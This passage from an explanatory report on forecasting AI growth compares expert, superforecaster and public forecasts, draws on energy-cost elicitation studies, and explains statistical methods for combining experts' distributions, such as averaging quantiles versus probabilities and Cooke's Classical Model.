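Superforecasters look much closer to the experts than the public does, partly because there were only 60 superforecasters, so a difference had to be larger to reach significance. Cliff's delta is a better measure. Across all possible pairs of an expert and a superforecaster, it is the share in which the expert's forecast is higher minus the share in which it is lower. On average, delta was 0.098 for experts against superforecasters and 0.16 for experts against the public. Ignoring ties, the expert expected more progress in 55% of pairs with a superforecaster and 58% of pairs with a member of the public.

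The differences were much larger on some questions. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

The groups can also differ in the width of their answers. For driverless cars, the typical quartiles were:

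| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Width in percentage points | 75th ÷ 25th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8% | 20% | 35% | 27 | 4.4 |
| Superforecasters | 4% | 8% | 20% | 16 | 5.0 |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 20% | 15 | 4.0 |

Superforecasters' ranges were narrower than experts' when measured in percentage points but wider when measured as ratios. Anyone comparing groups' forecasts of growth factors should therefore measure the ranges' widths on a log scale. Otherwise, a group that expects slower growth will look more certain because its numbers are smaller.

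Across all the questions that asked for a range, 49% of the variation in expert forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between individuals. For the public, the shares were 37% and 63%, so members of the public were more certain, relative to how much they disagreed, than experts were. Assuming bell curves, if outcomes were as spread out as each group's pooled forecasts, an individual expert's 50% intervals would contain the outcome about 30% of the time, and a member of the public's about 25%. Individuals in both groups would be overprecise even though the pooled forecasts were calibrated.

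That 49:51 split describes variation within and between individuals. It doesn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from background, but we can estimate that roughly from Cliff's delta. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped forecasts of equal width, a delta of 0.098 means that group membership explains less than 1% of the variation in forecasters' medians. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. For driverless cars in 2030, where delta was 0.37, the same calculation gives about 10%, so even there, knowing that a forecaster is an expert helps us fairly little in predicting her answer.

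### Kinds of expert

LEAP's experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Comparing every pair of these groups on the 68 forecasts gives 408 comparisons, of which 32 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The institute found no systematic differences between the groups, which counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress and company employees are optimistic.

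The groups are too small to rule out differences on particular questions. A comparison of 76 industry employees with 68 economists would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if delta were about 0.27 or more, so it would usually miss a delta of 0.16, the average difference between experts and the public. But if every pair of groups differed by 0.16 on every question, roughly a third of the comparisons would have been significant, and only 8% were. So large, general differences between the four kinds of expert are unlikely.

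### Forecasts of research, data centres and task length

Summaries of the later waves treat experts as one group. They include questions closer to the growth of AI inputs and abilities:

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Longest task that AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
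| Year when AI completes 8-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The data centre forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey wave from November and December 2025. Hyperscale data centres, those with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts, had a total capacity of 36 GW in 2024, so the three forecasts imply growth of 17%, 16% and 15% a year. Forecasters' backgrounds made almost no difference to these rates. The rates can't be converted into growth in training compute, because chips become more efficient and developers can devote a larger share of them to one model.

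The other two rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey wave from April and May 2026. Task length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the record on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies that the record doubles about every seven months. At that pace it would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, but their median date for 8 hours was 2030. The superforecasters' forecasts also imply 2027, a year before the date they gave. Members of the public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026. At a steady pace, the record would then reach 8 hours around the end of 2027, but their median date was ten years later.

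All three groups may have expected a slowdown, possibly for good reasons. They may also have based the near-term number on the trend and the date on a general impression of how far away such systems are. Either way, the groups nearly agreed about the rest of 2026 but disagreed by up to nine years about the date. The result of comparing backgrounds can therefore depend heavily on whether the elicitor asks for a level or a date.

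The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's wider impact has also narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The two groups of forecasters are also sometimes closer on catastrophic risks than they were in the pilot. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both consider a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050.

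### Knowledge of recent results

These differences may arise because AI specialists learn about recent progress sooner than superforecasters. Superforecasters would then give low forecasts when they rely on old information, as they did on the price of computing in 2022, and raise them after learning about the progress. The narrowing gap on AI's impact fits this explanation, although superforecasters' views could have changed for other reasons.

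LEAP provides background information with each question, including past figures where they exist, which makes it easier for non-specialists to catch up. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for experts and 29 for the public. Extra research may have made up for some of the superforecasters' lack of specialist knowledge.

But experts still underestimated progress, despite knowing the field. In the late 2025 wave, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the miss is less dramatic than it looks.

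Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest, 73% of whom claimed professional or academic experience of AI. They forecast most of the benchmark results well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated the result on a cybersecurity benchmark, expecting 62% when it was 82%.

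Respondents were much further off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion. Familiarity with AI benchmarks therefore didn't make them accurate on revenue, which matters for forecasts of training compute because developers have to pay for it.

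### Base rates

Superforecasters may also expect less change because they rely more on base rates, or how often similar events have happened before. This would explain why they did better than experts on hydrogen and worse on AI benchmarks. It fits less well with their higher forecast for AI-discovered drugs and their earlier date for 8-hour tasks.

Individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either trend extrapolation or a formula that assumed no change. The institute attributes the formulas' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. For training compute, the two formulas give very different forecasts, with growth of 1x a year if the record stays where it is and 5x if the trend continues. Advice to "start from the base rate" is only useful if the forecaster knows which formula to use.

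### Self-selection and employers' interests

People who accept an invitation to forecast AI may already have unusual views about it. In LEAP, 28% of responding experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worries about advanced AI are common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited experts but 8% of respondents. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and the typical forecast didn't change. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how exciting a computer scientist finds recent models.

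AI Digest recruited its respondents through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025, but the two halves were about equally accurate over the year. Self-selection can therefore shift a group's long-term forecasts a lot without noticeably changing the accuracy of its short-term forecasts.

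The effect of employers' interests is harder to test. Company leaders have publicly predicted much faster progress than LEAP's experts. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Commercial interest could explain such statements, but so could inside knowledge, or the fact that people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to found AI companies. The forecasts of LEAP's industry group didn't differ systematically from those of its other experts, but only 20 of the group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group's median could easily hide any bias at those firms.

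Superforecasters can have interests too. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected to the institute's account of a LEAP wave that asked superforecasters when AI would beat their benchmark. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that "bullish" is the wrong word for their answers and argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The objection may be correct, but the company has an obvious stake in how good human forecasters look next to machines.

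### Deference within teams

The experts who lowered their forecasts of AI spending during the 2022 tournament may have found the superforecasters' arguments convincing, or they may have deferred to a larger group with a reputation for accuracy. We can't tell which from their final forecasts.

Experts and superforecasters in LEAP give similar answers to most questions even though they fill in the surveys individually, so deference within teams isn't needed to explain the similarity. But participants can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute reports the results, which may make their answers in later waves less independent. An elicitor can preserve differences between the groups' answers by recording everyone's private answers before showing them anyone else's.

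### Training and feedback

Comparing superforecasters with AI specialists doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about AI, because superforecasters have also had far more practice making scored forecasts. If their intervals for compute growth were better calibrated, the cause could be talent, practice, feedback or the extra time they spend on each question.

LEAP provides a partial test of whether general forecasting skill leads people to expect slower AI progress. The institute split 832 members of the public into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on their answers to 24 short-term questions in an earlier project, on subjects such as temperatures and share prices. Across the same 68 AI forecasts, the more accurate half expected less progress than the other half on 28% and more on 22%, and the two halves didn't differ significantly on the rest. Skill therefore had little effect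 on the direction of their forecasts, and it probably doesn't explain why superforecasters tend to expect less progress than experts. However, 24 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and even the more accurate half were not superforecasters. Among the tournament's participants, short-term accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risks.

Research outside AI doesn't settle whether experts or generalist forecasters are more accurate. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a literature review, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. In the others, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or the groups were too small for their combined forecast to be reliable. The review also corrects a common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure comes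 from a comparison that used the forecasting project's best method for combining its participants' answers, so it doesn't compare individual forecasters with individual analysts.

Feedback has improved the intervals people give for series of numbers in the laboratory, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does the same for AI specialists forecasting compute. One useful design compares specialists' forecasts inside and outside their own fields, as *Long range subjective probability* does with forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. For AI growth rates, an experiment could vary both knowledge and training. Researchers would randomly choose half of the AI specialists and half of the superforecasters to take a short course in setting intervals, with feedback on practice questions about past training runs. In a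 second, independent random draw, they would choose half of each group to receive a briefing on current compute, spending and chip supply. If the briefing moved the superforecasters' medians towards the specialists', the original gap was probably due to a difference in knowledge. If the course widened intervals by a similar amount in both groups, lack of practice would explain more of the specialists' overprecision than their background would.

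## Evidence from energy technology forecasts

For almost two decades, energy researchers have asked specialists for percentiles of the future costs of reactors, solar panels and wind farms. Like forecasts of compute or efficiency, these are experts' judgements about the pace of technical progress. Researchers can now check some of the forecasts, and because many groups have run similar surveys, they can also compare answers by employer, country and interview method.

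### Interviews, employers and the width of ranges

Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, pooled 16 surveys in which 169 experts estimated costs in 2030 for nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. They measured each expert's uncertainty as

relative range = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) ÷ median

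and used a regression to separate the factors that might affect it.

| Comparison | Difference in relative range |
|---|---|
| Interviewed in person, against online or by post | 33% wider |
| Academics, against industry | 12% wider |
| Public sector, against industry | 6% wider (not significant) |
| Europeans, against Americans | 12% narrower |
| Carbon capture, against solar | 63% wider |

Ana's estimate of 2x to 8x, with a median of 4x, has a relative range of 1.5. Widening that by a third, to 2.0, gives 1.7x to 9.7x for a lognormal with the same median. Over five years, the upper end then compounds to 84,000-fold instead of 33,000-fold. Adjusting for the difference between academics and industry experts would change her range much less, to 1.9x to 8.6x.

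The wider ranges may not be wide enough. If Soll and Klayman's single ranges had been a third wider, their hit rate would have risen from 39% to about 50%, still far below 80%. Nobody can measure the hit rates of the energy forecasts until 2030.

Interviewed experts gave wider ranges than those surveyed online because their best-case costs were lower, while their worst-case costs were no higher. For compute, the equivalent would be a higher 90th percentile. Nemet and colleagues think a good interviewer prompts people to consider technical possibilities they would otherwise overlook. The online surveys also had extensive safeguards against overconfidence. Harvard's nuclear survey, for example, showed experts how badly scientists had judged their own uncertainty about the speed of light, asked for the outer percentiles before the median, and told them to imagine outcomes outside their range.

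But no one assigned experts to interviews at random. Harvard ran every remote survey except one on nuclear power, which the Italian foundation FEEM ran with a similar design. For the other four technologies, the regression therefore compares Harvard's questionnaires with everyone else's interviews. People who agree to an interview may also have broader views to begin with.

The question format also varied. The University of Massachusetts surveys, all done in person, asked for the probability of reaching particular goals and converted the answers into percentiles. All three of the interviewed experts on carbon capture came from those surveys, and their ranges were 87% wider than those of the eight who answered remotely. That gap could come from the interviews, the question format or who the three people were. Nemet and colleagues got similar overall results without the Massachusetts surveys,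 so the format probably doesn't explain the whole interview effect.

### Nuclear costs

An expert's employer can affect the central estimate as well as the range. Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, analysed forecasts of reactor construction costs from 67 experts. Public-sector experts gave medians 14% higher than academics did, and industry experts gave medians 32% higher. Americans' medians were 22% lower than Europeans'. Academics may have given lower medians because they think less about permits, labour and materials, and Europeans may have given higher ones because they had recently seen reactor projects go over budget.

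People who design models and people who build data centres might likewise answer questions about AI compute differently, because they have seen different things go wrong. The LEAP survey found no systematic differences between the types of expert it compared, but it didn't separate these two groups.

The 2013 results also cast doubt on the interview effect. In that analysis, experts who answered in person gave ranges about 40% narrower than the rest, whereas the 2017 analysis found that interviewed nuclear experts gave ranges 58% wider. (The 2013 percentages are unconverted log coefficients. The exact figures are 33% rather than 40%, and 37% rather than 32% for industry experts.) The 2013 difference wasn't significant at the 5% level, and only 3% of the answers came from in-person sessions, all with 12 experts surveyed by Carnegie Mellon. The 2017 analysis added four experts from the Massachusetts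 survey and used a different cost measure and statistical model.

Other differences in the width of experts' ranges changed too. In 2013, American nuclear experts gave significantly wider ranges than Europeans, and academics' ranges were no different from anyone else's. In 2017, the difference between American and European nuclear experts had almost disappeared, but academics gave ranges 21% wider than industry experts. An elicitor who can't afford interviews therefore shouldn't just widen everyone's online ranges by a third.

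### Ranges from experts and from past trends

Instead of asking experts, a forecaster can extrapolate past costs and use the variation in past progress to set a range. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same proportion every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same proportion each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, a technology's unit cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −b. If b is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies. It used only the data available at earlier dates to forecast costs that were already known, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

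Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon used both laws in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They made forecasts from various past years with four models, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, a research centre involved in the work, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies.

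Trend extrapolation also did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) likewise report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that outcomes too often fall outside experts' ranges. But Meng and colleagues don't claim models are better in general. They had few technologies to compare, and some of the experts' ranges did contain the outcome.

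The experts and the models both underestimated progress, and their median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are far from six independent tests. GPT-4 similarly affected several AI forecasts at once.

For 2030 costs, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. A similar model can provide a check on experts' ranges for training compute. Suppose that growth in OOM varies around a constant average with standard deviation s, independently from year to year. If a modeller estimates the average from m years of data and uses it to forecast average growth over the next T years, the standard deviation of his error is

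s × √(1 ÷ T + 1 ÷ m)

The first term covers random variation in future growth, and the second covers uncertainty about the underlying rate. With an invented s of 0.3 OOM, six years of data and a five-year forecast, the result is 0.18 OOM a year, which gives an 80% range of 2.9x to 8.5x around growth of 5x. If Ana's range is much narrower, the elicitor can ask what she knows that justifies it. The formula assumes that the underlying rate won't change, so it leaves out the risk that money or electricity runs short.

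For algorithmic efficiency, the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law can matter more than the width of the forecast range. Moore's law extrapolates over time, while Wright's law extrapolates over cumulative production, which can be replaced here with cumulative compute. Suppose efficiency grows 3x a year while compute grows 5x. Both methods give the same forecast as long as those rates continue. If compute growth then fell to 2x a year, the first method would still give 3x a year for efficiency, but the second would eventually give only 1.6x.

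Most of the energy surveys asked experts for costs under several levels of public research funding. The experts expected more funding to lower the best-case cost, but overall their ranges did not narrow with more funding. An AI survey could similarly ask how fast algorithmic efficiency would grow under fast and slow growth in training compute.

### Wind experts after a miss

Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 leading wind experts in 2015 for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), and repeated the survey with 140 experts in 2020. In both surveys, each expert gave a median, a low-cost case (the 10th percentile) and a high-cost case (the 90th) for the cost of electricity over a wind farm's lifetime.

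Between the surveys, costs fell much faster than even the typical expert's low-cost forecast. Changes in interest rates and steel prices, which the experts had been told to ignore, explain only a small part of the difference for onshore wind. The experts had predicted larger turbines, but nearly half of the increase in size they expected by 2030 happened in less than a third of the time. Governments had also started to award contracts through auctions, which put more pressure on prices than the experts may have expected.

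| | Total fall in cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, actual, 2014–2019 | 28%–36% | 6.4%–8.5% |
| Offshore wind, actual, 2014–2019 | 28%–49% | 6.4%–12.6% |
| Median forecasts in 2020, to 2035 | 17%–35% | 1.2%–2.7% |
| Median forecasts in 2020, to 2050 | 37%–49% | 1.5%–2.1% |

The forecast rows give the range across onshore, fixed offshore and floating offshore wind. In 2020, the experts expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the 2015 group had predicted, almost entirely because they started from a lower current cost. They predicted about the same percentage falls as in 2015 in the median, low-cost and high-cost cases, so the large miss in the earlier forecasts had not changed the expected rate of progress or the uncertainty about it.

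The 2020 median forecast for onshore wind may turn out to be right. Onshore costs fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of capacity between 2014 and 2019, far above the long-run rate of 10% to 20%, and a return to that rate is plausible. The median implies a 13% fall per doubling, and Berkeley Lab describes the experts' onshore forecasts as fairly consistent with long-term experience. Keeping the forecast ranges the same width is harder to defend, because the outcome had just fallen outside most experts' ranges.

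AI forecasters face the same choice when they learn of a training run much larger than they expected. Raising the estimated starting level tenfold raises the forecast for ten years later tenfold, while raising the growth rate from 4x to 6x a year raises it 58-fold. The elicitor should therefore ask whether the surprise changed the expert's estimate of the current level, the growth rate or both.

In 2015, the experts who turned out to be more accurate gave lower cost estimates and a wider gap between their median and low-cost estimates. Costs fell so far that anyone who leaned towards low estimates would have scored well, so this doesn't show that these experts were more skilled. Type of employer had no statistical relationship with accuracy. Experts with broad knowledge of the market or of several regions did better on onshore wind, and a group that the researchers had identified in advance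 as leading experts did better on offshore wind.

Extrapolating long-run trends would have been no more accurate for onshore wind and probably worse for offshore wind, where costs had been rising in some studies. This seems to conflict with Meng and colleagues' results, but the wind researchers looked at central forecasts, while much of the models' advantage in Meng and colleagues' comparison was in their ranges. A model's range can contain the outcome even when its median is poor, if the range reflects how much progress has varied in the past.

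### From energy costs to AI growth

Compute has grown so fast that the same proportional error in an expert's growth rate distorts her forecast far more than it would for energy costs. Suppose wind costs fall 8% a year and an expert expects 4%. After five years, her forecast is about 24% too high. If compute grows 5x a year and she expects half that growth in orders of magnitude, or about 2.2x a year, her forecast after five years is too low by a factor of about 56. Forecasters therefore can't apply percentage corrections from energy surveys to growth factors.

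Compute records are also more erratic than energy costs. The cost of wind power is an average over many projects, while the size of the largest training run depends on a few companies and grows in jumps. For that reason alone, short-term compute forecasts should have wider ranges.

Energy forecasts have erred in both directions, so experts' underestimates of solar progress don't justify raising every forecast of compute. Solar and wind became cheaper than nearly everyone expected, and pv magazine reports that today's solar prices already match about half of one study's cost projections for 2050. But forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen to become cheap too soon.

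The causes of the errors are more likely to apply to AI forecasts. Wind experts underestimated how much competition and rising demand would change their industry, as AI forecasters did when they expected spending on training to stay flat. An elicitor could ask separately about investment, chip supply and power, then calculate compute growth from the answers.

Some energy researchers have stopped asking experts for costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much it needs customising. Analysts then use the past record of similar technologies to turn the ratings into rates of cost reduction. When Sievert and colleagues tested the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels in 2024, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. However,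 it is easier for a range to overlap with actual costs than to contain them, and experts may rate a technology differently once they know how its costs turned out. AI also has few comparable technologies from which to estimate these rates.

Even energy forecasts are hard to score, because estimates of what actually happened differ. Published estimates of the fall in offshore wind costs from 2014 to 2019 run from 28% to 49%, so on a log scale the fastest estimated rate is about twice the slowest. The same ratio is about 4.5 for algorithmic efficiency, where estimates run from 2.5x to 60x a year, and 1.3 for training compute, where Epoch AI's interval is 4x to 6x. The record of energy forecasts is therefore a reasonable, if distant, guide to how well experts might forecast training compute. It is a much weaker guide for algorithmic efficiency, because researchers still measure its growth in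 very different ways.

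## Combining answers into one prior

After fitting a distribution to each expert's answers, a modeller has to merge these distributions into one for each growth rate. The averaging method can more than double the width of the prior, and so can a correction for overprecision. A modeller who plans to multiply compute by efficiency also needs to know how the two growth rates are related.

### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

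Suppose three experts forecast average growth in training compute. Their medians are 2x, 4x and 8x a year (0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 OOM), and each expert's distribution is a bell curve in OOM with a standard deviation of 0.10.

To average quantiles, the modeller takes the mean of the three experts' 10th percentiles, then the mean of their medians, and so on. To average probabilities, he picks a growth rate, such as 5x, averages the experts' probabilities that growth will stay below it, and repeats this for other rates. He can get the same result in a simulation by choosing an expert at random for each draw and sampling from her distribution.

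Both methods give a mean of 0.60 OOM. For bell curves, averaging quantiles also averages the standard deviations, so the result is 0.10. Averaging probabilities adds the experts' disagreement:

variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

Here that is 0.010 + 0.060 = 0.070, and the standard deviation is 0.27.

| Method | Standard deviation (OOM a year) | 80% interval per year | Upper end compounded over five years |
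|---|---|---|---|
| Average the quantiles | 0.10 | 3.0x–5.4x | 4,500-fold |
| Average the probabilities | 0.27 | 1.8x–9.0x | 60,000-fold |

The quantile average is identical to the middle expert's distribution, so it doesn't show that the other two disagreed with her. Like other averages of growth rates, it also depends on the unit used to measure growth, whereas averaging probabilities gives the same distribution in any unit.

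Statisticians disagree about which method is better. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the quantile average is always sharper than the probability average. The quantile average also did better in their tests on economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the probability average was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

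*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion using data from 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. Cooke tested whether the true values were consistent with each combined distribution. At the 5% level, he rejected the quantile average in 28 studies and the probability average in only two, about as many as chance would produce if the probability average were perfectly calibrated.

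Cooke's main objection is that the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the three medians were 2x, 11x and 60x, roughly the range of published estimates for algorithmic efficiency, the standard deviation of the quantile average would still be 0.10 OOM. Its 80% interval would run from 8x to 15x, a range that two of the three experts give almost no probability. The probability average would have a standard deviation of 0.61 OOM.

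Both results may be right for their own data. If every expert is calibrated, averaging probabilities makes the result too wide, because it adds the experts' disagreement to uncertainty that each had already stated in full. That extra width is a useful correction when the experts are overprecise. About three quarters of the experts in Cooke's studies failed the same 5% test individually, and their intervals often didn't overlap. Professional forecasters of GDP see much the same data, so they probably disagree less.

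Forecasts of next year's compute may resemble forecasts of GDP, because specialists know the trend and many of the projects under construction. Forecasts over five years, and most forecasts of efficiency, are closer to Cooke's cases, so averaging probabilities is the safer default for them. Neither method helps when experts have defined efficiency differently. In that case, the modeller should choose one definition and ask them again.

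Averaging probabilities can also improve the central estimate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a question that asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, the average of the medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the averaged distributions. Averaging the medians in OOM would probably reduce this gap for growth rates, because one very high answer has less influence on a log scale.

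Cooke does recommend averaging quantiles for interpolation. If an expert has forecast the largest training run in 2028 and in 2032, and the model needs a forecast for 2030, averaging the two sets of quantiles on a log scale gives a sensible distribution. Averaging the probabilities instead could make 2030 look more uncertain than 2032.

### Why median percentiles are not a group interval

Surveys often report the median of the respondents' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles. For the three experts forecasting compute, these are 2.7x and 5.8x, which are the middle expert's answers. She gives growth a 90% chance of falling in that range, but the other two each put the chance at about 9%, so the average is 36%. Averaging the three experts' probability distributions instead would give the group a 90% interval of 1.6x to 10.2x.

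When comparing the 2022 tournament's forecasts with Cotra's, Hadshar treats the median 5th and 95th percentiles as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. The two aren't equivalent, because a confidence interval for a group's median gets narrower as more people answer, while the typical forecaster's 5th to 95th percentile range does not.

A modeller can't recover the group's distribution from the published medians alone, because they don't show how much the experts disagreed. In the LEAP survey, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts. With that split, the standard deviation of the group's distribution is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert's, and a typical expert's 90% interval contains only about 75% of the group's probability. Survey organisers could avoid the problem by publishing anonymised individual answers.

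### Cooke's method

Simple averages give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In the 1980s Cooke developed a method, usually called the Classical Model, that weights experts by their performance on test questions. Each expert answers the questions the modeller cares about and about ten test questions from the same field. The expert doesn't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

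Her three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N test questions, the analyst calculates

2 × N × sum of [observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)]

over the four ranges, counting an empty range as zero. He then finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is her score for statistical accuracy.

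Suppose Ana answers ten test questions, and all ten true values fall inside her 90% intervals, five below her medians and five above. Her result is 2.1 and her accuracy score is 0.55. For Ben, five true values fall outside his 90% intervals, two below and three above. Of the other five, three fall between his 5th percentile and his median, and two between his median and his 95th percentile. His result is 10.6 and his accuracy score is 0.014.

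The analyst multiplies this score by a score for informativeness, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over the range of all the experts' answers. Halving the width of the intervals roughly doubles informativeness, so if Ben's intervals are half as wide as Ana's, her weight is still about 20 times his. The analyst gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff, which he sets where the combined distribution scores best. He then takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probabilities.

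In each study, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, but the improvement came from narrower distributions. The average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The method therefore seems to remove unnecessary width while slightly reducing accuracy.

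Some researchers have found a smaller advantage for performance weights, or none. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews their work. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of his 14 studies, which wasn't statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the analysis to 40.

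Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail from the record gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast for the missing tail falls to 32%. This is a fair criticism of the test, but Cooke helped to write both favourable reviews, and the main comparison in those reviews uses the same score that sets the weights. Independent tests using the quantile score would be more convincing.

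An expert's performance on ten questions may also be mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues checked this by shuffling answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better at this than others, although they estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of studies.

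Individual weights can still be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets tested 20 experts on 16 questions. Across the 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions to set the weights, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert. Relying on one expert is risky for AI growth rates, because disagreement between experts is some of the best evidence of how uncertain the rates are. A modeller could limit the risk by averaging the performance weights with equal weights.

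Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, and much of the work goes into finding good test questions. For training compute, an elicitor could ask about:

- the training compute of particular models, where the developer has disclosed it but few people know the figure
- how many AI chips a manufacturer will ship next quarter
- how much power a particular data centre will use by a given date
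- the share of a chip's maximum speed that a developer achieved in a large training run
- how much the price of renting a particular chip will change in six months

The questions should depend on different events, since ten questions about the boom after ChatGPT would mostly test whether an expert saw it coming. Some should be about the future, because someone who remembers model sizes well may still be bad at forecasting investment. Experts could look up many of the past figures, so the elicitor would have to ask about those in an interview.

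Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too disputed to be good tests of experts. Cooke and colleagues suggest starting from the ideal experiment for the question of interest, because somebody may have done a smaller version without publishing it. An elicitor's team could also run its own experiment, training small language models with 2020 and 2025 methods until they reach the same score, then asking the experts to estimate the ratio of the compute used. The measured ratio would be exact for that experiment, but the experts' answers wouldn't show whether they could extrapolate to the largest models.

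### Widening intervals by past hit rates

Cooke's method uses calibration questions to weight the experts but doesn't adjust their answers. If every expert gives intervals that are too narrow, the weighted average may be too narrow as well. To correct this, the modeller can widen the experts' intervals according to their past hit rate.

Assuming bell-curve errors, the multiplier for an 80% interval is

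1.28 ÷ the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the actual hit rate

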